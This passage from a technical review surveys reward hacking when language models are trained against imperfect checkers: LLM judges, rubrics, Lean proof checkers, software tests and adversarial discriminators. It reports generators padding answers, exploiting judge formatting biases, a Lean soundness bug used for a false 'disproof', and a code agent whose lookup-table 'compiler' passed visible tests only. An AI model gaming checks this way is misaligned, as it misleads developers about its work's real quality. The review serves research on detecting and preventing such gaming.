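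The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The reasoning judges in this study could learn only from the standard's verdicts, because it gave no reasons. Liu and colleagues' generators gamed the judges that had learned in a similar way. Both studies therefore suggest that reasoning can improve a judge's test results without making it safer to train generators with. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a small follow-up with another standard was inconclusive.

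A checker's test accuracy is more useful when the checker only chooses among finished answers. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted how well the models did at best-of-N selection. When the reward models were used for training, the results also depended on whether the reward model and the generator came from the same model family. This difference makes sense because a fixed test set can represent the original model's answers, and selection only picks from answers that model produces.

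Training also needs a judge that can tell similar answers apart, since GRPO learns nothing from tied scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that scored it from 0 to 10. The scale produced fewer ties, and it led to the better generator in 10 of 16 comparisons, although it did not make the judges consistently more accurate.

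### How much a stronger judge helps

Stronger judges reduce gaming, and experiments on maths problems show this without relying on another language model as the standard. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small generators on school maths against frozen judges. The judges saw the generator's solution but not the correct answer, and replied only "yes" or "no". The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The last row is a control in which the reward was based on the correct answers instead of a judge's reply.

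| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Generator's accuracy, before | Generator's accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Correct answers | – | – | 61% | 65% |

The largest judge ended with a false-acceptance rate of 54%, about the same as the smallest judge's before training. It prevented the loss of accuracy that the smallest judge caused. But it didn't produce the improvement that correct answers did, even though it accepted more and more of the generator's work. In one solution it accepted, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 8 and Quincy draws 28. Every step is right except the last, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

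A judge's size reliably predicts its false-acceptance rate only within a family of models. When Wang trained an even smaller generator against three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the false-acceptance rate ended at 47% for Qwen, 76% for Llama and 89% for OLMo. These judges were small and gave no reasoning, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best current judges.

Raychev and colleagues also found that larger judges produced better generators, even when the judge was already larger than the generator. The main objection to larger judges is cost, because the judge grades every answer at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as their training judge and reserved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, for occasional checks.

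### Judge errors under a rubric

In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own rubric with weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria marked as met. The rubric makes the standard of quality explicit, but the judge can still mark criteria wrongly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often training exploits such errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both fields.

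Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and checked how many of these credits the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

Suppose the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria, and all three panel members agree that four of them are not met. The exploitation rate is then 40%. This is a cautious estimate of the false discovery rate among new credits, because a credit does not count as exploited if even one panel member supports it.

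With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the generator was mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The two generators also differed on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The one trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge improved almost to the end of training.

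The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made much the same kinds of error. About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required drugs. Another third went to answers that never stated the required point, which the judge had read into them. The rest went to answers on the right topic that did not make the specific claim.

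Liu and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as their standard, and their generators learned to mislead it. Its good record as the strong judge may therefore not hold under longer or different training.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether judges need to see the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the two judges still gave credit for 93% and 95%. The required content did affect the verdict, but much less than it should have. Some of the edited answers may have kept traces of the deleted content, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

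### When every grade is right and the rubric is incomplete

A more accurate judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. Suppose a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe with a blood-pressure drug, and the rubric rewards an answer for mentioning the interaction, listing warning signs and advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer can do all three and still run to two pages, with padding and a false claim about the dose. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give it full marks, because the rubric does not penalise length or false claims.

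Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in their medical run with the strong judge. When the three models on the panel compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained generator to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. The table shows how the ratings without the rubric changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

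| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics suggest why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% required a claim to be true or something undesirable to be absent. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that rewarded containing something, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% among the rest. The answers became almost three times as long and made more false claims.

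The ratings without the rubric are not a neutral measure of quality. The panel had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down long answers with errors, both of which the rubrics neglected. The panel members are also language models, which tend to share mistakes when they act as judges. Still, the instructions describe what most patients would want from medical advice, and the panel's ratings fell on four of the five qualities shown.

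A stronger judge helped here too. Compared with the weak judge, it roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. It did not make the trained generator better overall than the original model in either field.

### Diagnosing an accidental case

Developers usually notice metric gaming when a result is suspiciously good. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs with different models and rewards, only one of which went wrong. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained only on factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o judged its answers. After about 400 steps, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a question set not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

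The judge was given the reference answer, so Su could check its verdicts with a text search. On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of answers as correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference answer. The original model's answers contained it 8.0% of the time, so training had not improved accuracy. About 85% of the answers marked correct lacked the reference answer. (The post's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, but its table gives it as a share of all answers.) Su does not explain why the sample's 31.3% is so far below the peak of 95%.

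Next, Su ran the judge five times on the same answers. It marked between 32% and 34% as correct each time, so random noise was not the cause and averaging repeated verdicts would not have helped. The cause seemed to be formatting, since this generator used far more headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context" than the others.

To test that explanation, Su had GPT-4o add the same kind of formatting to answers from several models without changing their content, and then judged them again. The other models' scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The gamed generator's score rose by 10 points on SimpleQA and fell by 4 on HotpotQA. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the other models' scores rose more, and the gamed generator's score fell slightly on both sets.

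This is good evidence that formatting influenced the judge, though not quite proof, as Su calls it. The models that reformatted the answers can answer many of the questions themselves and may have added correct facts, which would also explain why the stronger model produced larger gains. Repeating the text search on the reformatted answers would have shown whether they did.

Su then replaced the judge's long instructions, which included worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line version. The judge now only had to decide whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. The problem did not return in any of the many later runs. Only one run in 16 had gone wrong before, so this doesn't prove that the new instructions are safe, but it suggests that more detailed instructions are not automatically harder to game.

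### Planting the judge's errors

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's errors a generator will learn to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed with a deliberate error. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. The generator trains on the total, while the researchers track the two scores separately.

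The generator, Qwen3-4B, gamed the reward in six of the eight combinations of four features and two tasks. In those runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The generator began to exploit blessings in health answers by step 68, but took until step 478 to exploit self-praise when following instructions. It generally found features sooner if they often appeared in good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced them along with those answers. This suggests that a judge's most dangerous errors are those that favour habits already common in good work, such as clear headings.

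The gaming lowered the generator's HealthBench score. The generator scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted feature, and only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Some generators that gamed the checker still scored about as well as before on a general benchmark judged by a language model, so such benchmarks can miss the problem.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the step at which gaming begins. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs with gaming. A real judge has many overlapping biases, which would probably be harder to detect than one planted feature.

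### Two faults, two kinds of cure

Judge errors and rubric omissions can both raise the score without improving the work, but detecting them takes different tests. To find judge errors, a developer can have people or a much stronger judge grade the same answers on the same criteria. If they often deny credit that the original judge gave, the original judge is making errors. To find omissions, the developer needs to have people compare whole answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric. If they prefer the earlier answers even though the grades are right, the rubric is missing something.

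Judge error calls for a more accurate judge or stricter rules for giving credit. Fan and Yoon require three scores for each criterion, and only the lowest is used: whether the answer meets the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. An answer that seems to meet a criterion but lacks the required content therefore gets no credit for it, if the judge notices the gap. Lai and colleagues instead trained judges to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. On one test, their 14-billion-parameter judge relied on unsound reasons for 29% of its correct verdicts, compared with 47% for a judge trained on verdicts alone. The two judges were almost equally accurate, but generators did better when trained against judges that had learned to give sound reasons.

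An incomplete rubric needs new criteria or penalties. Fan and Yoon multiply the reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of an answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer that scores 0 for concision loses half its reward, however many criteria it meets. They also reword vague criteria during training, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Their full method beat ordinary rubric training by about 2.5 to 3.2 points on the hardest HealthBench questions, but this gain combines the effects of fixing incomplete rubrics and vague criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair rubrics before training begins.

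Some remedies reduce gaming without correcting either fault. Yang and colleagues randomly leave out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut works every time. In their science run without this change, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%, while the training judge's score kept rising. With the change, the stronger judge's score still fell, but only to about 53%. This method can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work the direct test of adding them, which is to train again with more criteria for what an answer should avoid.

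## When the checker is a program

Some checkers are ordinary programs, such as test suites and proof checkers. A program applies the same rule to every output, so a confident tone or neat layout can't affect the result as it can when the checker is a language model. The rule may still leave out part of what the developer wants, and a generator can then pass without doing that part. There is more room for metric gaming when the rule captures less of the goal.

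### Proof checkers

Proof checkers leave the least room for gaming the check. Lean, a widely used one, takes a theorem and its proof in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. But Lean's own code can have bugs, and the release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that the developers fixed in July. According to the post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, had exploited the bug. The developers advise anyone who handles untrusted proofs to keep an independent checker up to date as well.

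Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose the goal is to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version omits the requirement that the two numbers be prime. The statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it that doesn't prove the original claim.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows what this check involves. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a formula whose clauses have three variables each. It states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn). OpenAI's model found an algorithm that takes time

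(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where m is the number of clauses. Divided by n, the second exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The machine-checked theorem is therefore not quite the printed one, though it still refutes the hypothesis.

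Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm in the paper tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof is therefore enough to settle the hypothesis but doesn't help solve 3-SAT faster in practice.

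Comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning can make a language model the judge again. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper on its own refutation as saying that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. But people can compare the statement with its meaning themselves much faster than they can check a whole proof. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. Readers also need to check the definitions behind each statement, such as the definition of running time.

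### Graders with a list of required actions

Everyday tasks rarely have a formal statement, but people can write down the results of some in advance. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for AI agents that use the apps on a simulated phone. For each task, human annotators listed the required actions that change something, such as ordering a cab if a colleague hasn't replied within three minutes. The grader checks that the agent took all of these actions, on time and in a workable order. It compares fixed details exactly and uses a language model only for flexible ones, such as the wording of a message.

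On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs the grader accepted had succeeded, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language-model judge working alone. These and other figures from Froger and colleagues imply that the judge accepted about a third of the failed runs and the grader less than 1%. The comparison used a fixed set of runs, so it doesn't show how accurate the grader would remain if agents were trained against it.

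### Tests that a code agent can see

Software tests usually capture less of the goal, because a program has to handle far more cases than anyone can write down. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass has no reason to work on behaviour they don't cover. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of loop raised the visible score without improving the work.

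In 43 of the tasks, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. As a held-out check, the researchers put the kernels into whole models and measured how fast those models trained. Another ten tasks covered problems such as scheduling and packing. The agents saw a few examples of each problem, and the researchers used a full hidden set for the final score. The agents took 100 steps per run and ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

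The visible score rose without any real gain in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the others. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100. A single edit can raise the visible score without a real gain, for example by tuning a kernel to a narrow range of input sizes.

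The 73.8% may include honest work, which can also fail the held-out check. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which a timing test can easily miss. Whether or not the work was honest, a developer who saw the score rise over 100 steps would have been misled.

Asking the agents to review their own history for signs of gaming gave erratic results. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps lowered the rate of gaming on kernels from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower it, so the drop at 15% may be largely due to chance. Reviewing after every new best score lowered the rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other tasks.

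Selecting for a score doesn't always make agents more prone to gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own software, with versions selected by a numerical grade. On 38 kernel tests not used in that selection, later versions gamed the visible score less often than earlier ones. The researchers could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

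Larger programs give a generator more ways to pass the tests without meeting the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks. The 90th percentile of the difference between visible and held-out pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

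The most blatant exploit came from an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

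Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the features failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the difference between visible and held-out pass rates from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. Some of what Zhao and colleagues count as reward hacking therefore probably comes only from the difficulty of building a large program.

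Human supervision doesn't make up for a missing kind of test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under continuous supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. It scored 83.3% on the held-out tests in *SpecBench*, even though about half of those tests came from that suite. Most of the failures were invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it doesn't test for this. It has the same kind of gap as the medical rubrics that rewarded what an answer contained and rarely penalised false claims.

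Tests in well-known benchmarks also let wrong work through. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model fixes a real software problem and tests decide whether the fix works. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan (2026), which found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accept an incorrect fix. Those tests may still reject almost every other wrong fix, so 28.5% is not the rate at which wrong fixes pass. In a loop, however, the generator needs to find only one wrong fix that passes.

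### A task with a computable true score

Held-out tests are also incomplete, so the coding studies could only estimate true quality. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can calculate true quality. The task uses access-control policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. These features combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out the decision for every combination.

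The generator, Qwen3-4B, reads a case, the policy and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation names the features that led to the decision and no others. The program finds them by looking for *minimal sufficient reasons*. These are sets of features that settle the decision whatever values the other features take, but no longer settle it if any one feature is removed from the set.

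The true score, which Arunkumar and colleagues call faithfulness, combines two quantities:

- Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall, R, is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites.

The score is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. Suppose an explanation cites eight features, and three of them make up the only minimal sufficient reason. Then P is 3/8 and R is 1, so the score is about 0.55.

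Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of the generator against seven kinds of deliberately faulty checker. The exact program also scored every output, but those scores did not affect the training. The generator began with a true score of 0.731 on held-out policies. In two runs that used the exact score as the reward instead, the generator reached 0.838 and 0.905.

The table lists each checker's *selection error*, the chance that it gives the higher score to the worse of two texts with different true scores. A tie counts as half an error. The average error is positive if the checker's scores are too high on average and negative if they are too low. Where a cell has two true scores, they come from two runs.

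| Checker | Selection error | Average error | True score after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only, ignoring precision | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome only: is the stated decision right? | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.714 | No signal left |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.821 | Slight dilution |
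| Random errors, 15% | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Outdated policy with a rule missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.865 | No harm |

The sufficiency checker doesn't penalise irrelevant features, so the generator learned to pad its explanations with them. In the first run, the checker's score ended at 0.940 on the held-out policies, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and got a perfect score from the checker. The explanations became slightly shorter even as they cited more features, so a developer who only tracked length would have missed the padding. The recall-only checker doesn't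 penalise irrelevant features either, and it led to the same padding.

The generator stopped learning from the outcome-only checker almost at once. The prompt already gives the decision, so nearly every explanation states it correctly and gets the maximum score. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the scores in a group were tied, so GRPO-type training had no signal. The generator's true score drifted slightly below its starting point while the checker's score stayed at its maximum.

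Random errors in the checker weakened the training signal. For each feature, the checker had a 5%, 15% or 30% chance of misreading whether the explanation cited it. With ten features and a 15% error rate, about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰) contain at least one misreading. Training still improved the generator at the 5% rate, but made it worse at 15% and 30%. In an earlier set-up that didn't limit the size of each update, the 15% rate reduced the true score to 0.083, so the damage from random errors also depends on how stable the training is.

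The outdated policy scored explanations much too low, but this did no harm because it ranked them almost correctly and GRPO-type training uses only relative scores. The language-model judge also did no harm in its one run, but its task was unusually easy. It only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the exact formula then calculated the score.

### Auditing a checker before training

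Selection error can be useful because a developer can measure it before training a generator. Arunkumar and colleagues used templates to write six kinds of text for each of 60 cases, including a faithful explanation, one that cites every feature and one that gives only the decision. They then compared each checker's preferences with the exact scores. A short trial run can show how often all the answers in a group get the same score.

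They combine these measurements in a formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

The formula estimates damage, the loss in true score compared with training on the exact reward, as β × s × u. Here s is the selection error, u is the share of training steps in which the scores differ, and β is 1.81 for generous checkers and 0.77 for harsh ones. In the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547. With β at 1.81, the estimate is 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. Arunkumar and colleagues chose the values of β to fit these runs after seeing the results, so the close match is not a successful prediction.

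The audit was more informative about the language-model judge. The judge's scores were too high early in training, so the researchers informally expected the generator to game it. But the audit found that the judge ranked texts well, and the run went as the audit suggested.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a judge's agreement with the standard on a fixed test set predicted almost nothing about the results of training. The audit probably did better because its texts included bad explanations of the kind a generator could learn to write. The audit would not catch an exploit that nobody thought to include. It also requires true scores for comparison, which most tasks lack, so people would usually have to rank the texts instead.

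### Generous and harsh errors

A checker that scores too generously can reinforce a bad habit in the generator. If it overrates explanations that cite everything, training makes them more common, and the generator keeps getting undeserved reward. Scoring too harshly denies credit for good work, which wastes part of the training signal but often doesn't favour any particular bad habit. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore advise developers who can't make a checker accurate to make it too harsh.

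The original runs support this only weakly. The sufficiency checker, which is generous, and the checker with 15% random errors had similar selection errors, and both did damage of about 0.19 to 0.23. The sufficiency checker looks worse only after adjusting for the many steps in which its scores were all equal. The difference was clearer when the experiment was repeated with different training software, PyTorch. In two runs, the sufficiency checker did damage of 0.083 and 0.093, and the one with 15% random errors did 0.018 and 0.012.

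But the harsh checkers that did substantial damage all made random errors, while the sufficiency and recall-only checkers made systematic ones. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generosity. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), who added both kinds of error at random to verdicts on school maths and found that rejecting right answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones. Generous errors therefore seem most dangerous when they consistently favour something the generator can easily produce.

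### What did not replicate

Padding appeared again in the PyTorch runs, but the damage was much smaller. The sufficiency checker reduced the true score in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The formula had predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first comparison, but the actual loss was 0.084. The audit can therefore identify a checker that is likely to cause padding, but it can't be used to predict how much the padding will lower the true score.

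Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the length of training, but none accounted for it. The generator's starting ability did affect whether damage appeared. With a weak version of another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss was 0.017, indistinguishable from zero. More preparation before the same training raised the loss to 0.087. No generator in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown how larger models would respond.

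They also adapted 14 real access-control policies. Training on these produced no measurable damage, probably because the task was too easy for the generator to learn much. The generator that had learned to pad on the artificial policies also padded on five real ones, citing nearly every feature. Its average score of 0.779 was still the highest of the six models tested, though the differences were within the noise. The formula lets high recall compensate for low precision, and on these policies it penalised padding too little for the padding to show in the score.

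## Retraining the checker as the generator changes

The main attraction of the adversarial form is that its checker keeps learning, so it can close each loophole as the generator finds it. In the distillation experiments, retraining the discriminator prevented the jump in length that occurred when it was frozen. Whether retraining closes loopholes more generally depends on how the checker learns that the new outputs are bad.

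### Why a frozen checker goes stale

As the generator changes, a frozen checker has to score outputs further and further from its training data, where its scores are mostly extrapolation. The direct remedy is to collect new labels. In iterated RLHF, people compare pairs of the generator's latest answers, developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the generator trains against the new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with small models. The generator had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers, comparing pairs of the current generator's answers to 1,000 instructions.

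Over the rounds, the small reward models came to agree more closely with the large one, and the generator's true score rose. The gains mostly faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every design the researchers tried. Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round worked much better than training on only the latest ones.

The results also depended on where the generator started each round. Restarting from the original model was reliable but limited how far training could go. Starting from later versions often failed to undo early overoptimisation, so a better checker doesn't necessarily remove behaviour the generator learned from a worse one. Because the large model both supplied the labels and measured the result, the experiment can't show what happens when the labeller has blind spots.

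A frozen checker can stay accurate as the generator changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter generator trained against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge once, on answers from four other models, and then froze it. They compared its estimates with an answer key on all 25,600 answers the generator wrote during a run. The estimates differed from the actual share of right answers by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the generator's true accuracy. This result comes from one small generator, but a developer with a judge this accurate would gain little from retraining it.

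### A moving target and forgotten faults

Retraining the discriminator makes the reward less stable. The best discriminator scores an answer by log(p/q), where p is how often the teacher gives that answer and q is how often the student does. Each update to the student changes q, which changes the scores the student is then trained to increase.

The discriminator can also forget how to score bad answers that the student has stopped giving. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, Meta, 2026) describes a prompt with three kinds of answer: a correct one, a made-up one and an unhelpful refusal. If the student switches from making things up to refusing, the discriminator's new batches contain refusals and hardly any made-up answers. Its scores for made-up answers can then drift upwards, and the student may go back to them.

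To remedy this, they keep a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer from a recent version of the student. Half of each discriminator batch comes from the pool and half from the current student. The old comparisons replace new ones, so training the discriminator takes no extra computation. The student still trains only on its own fresh answers.

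Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with the same numbers as the earlier two-answer example, in which the teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student does the reverse. Without the pool, A outscores B by log 16, or 2.77, as before. Now suppose the pool comes from versions of the student that gave each answer half the time. The discriminator's batch is an even mixture of the two sources:

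- A makes up (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 of the student answers in the batch, so p/q is 0.8/0.35 = 2.29.
- B makes up (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, so p/q is 0.2/0.65 = 0.31.

The gap is now log 7.43, or 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but a sudden swing in the student's behaviour has less effect on the reward. In this example, the smaller gap wouldn't change the student's training, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. With many kinds of answer, the pool shrinks some gaps more than others, which does change the training.

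The pool also introduces an error. If the student has reached the teacher's 80% while the pool still averages 50%, the mixture has A at 65%, and A outscores B by log 2.15, or 0.77. The student already matches the teacher, so this reward would push it too far. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate overall if it removes more noise than it adds bias, but they don't show that their runs meet this condition. The bias is probably small, because the pool holds only about the last 16 of 748 updates. For the same reason, the pool offers little protection against a fault that disappears for more than about 16 updates and then returns.

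Ma and colleagues tested the pool by repeating Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) with the same GPT-5-Chat answers. Three judges rated the students on four sets of prompts, where a score of 50 meant a student's answer was rated equal to a reference answer.

| Student | Judge | Plain fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
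| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1 to 2 points on average and helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. Those combinations share prompts and reference answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate tests. The judges are also all language models, which may all favour some feature of the new answers. Still, the gain from the pool is often as large as the gain from adversarial training. For the Qwen student, two of the three judges gave GAD and plain fine-tuning almost the same scores.

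Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest one. Guessing would give 50%. In the one run they report in detail, accuracy fell below that level six times without the pool, reaching 41% at its lowest, and once with the pool, at 46%. Average accuracy was about 90% either way, so such drops were rare even without the pool. Part of the difference may come from the students, since each discriminator scored a different one.

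### Guarding a task reward in music

A discriminator can also protect another checker from gaming. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody without knowing which notes come next. The task reward came mostly from learned models that score how well chords fit a melody. A generator can score well by repeating a few safe chords. A musician who tried an earlier system trained this way complained of getting "the same two chords".

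Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learned to tell the generator's chord sequences from those in real songs. It gives the generator a reward of −log(1 − D), where D is its estimate of the probability that a sequence is real. A sequence rated at 50% earns 0.69, and one rated at 90% earns 2.30. Monotonous chords fit the melody but lose this reward because they are easy to recognise as artificial, while realistic chords that ignore the melody lose the task reward.

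If the discriminator learns too quickly, it rejects everything and the generator gets no useful signal. Wu and colleagues therefore limited how often they updated it. For the first 200 training steps, they updated it once for every five generator updates. After that, they updated it only when the generator had caught up enough for its average reward from the discriminator over the last three steps to exceed 1.0. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to rating the generated chords as about 63% likely to be real. The discriminator was updated 67 times in 1,000 steps, and only 27 of those updates came in the last 800.

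| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
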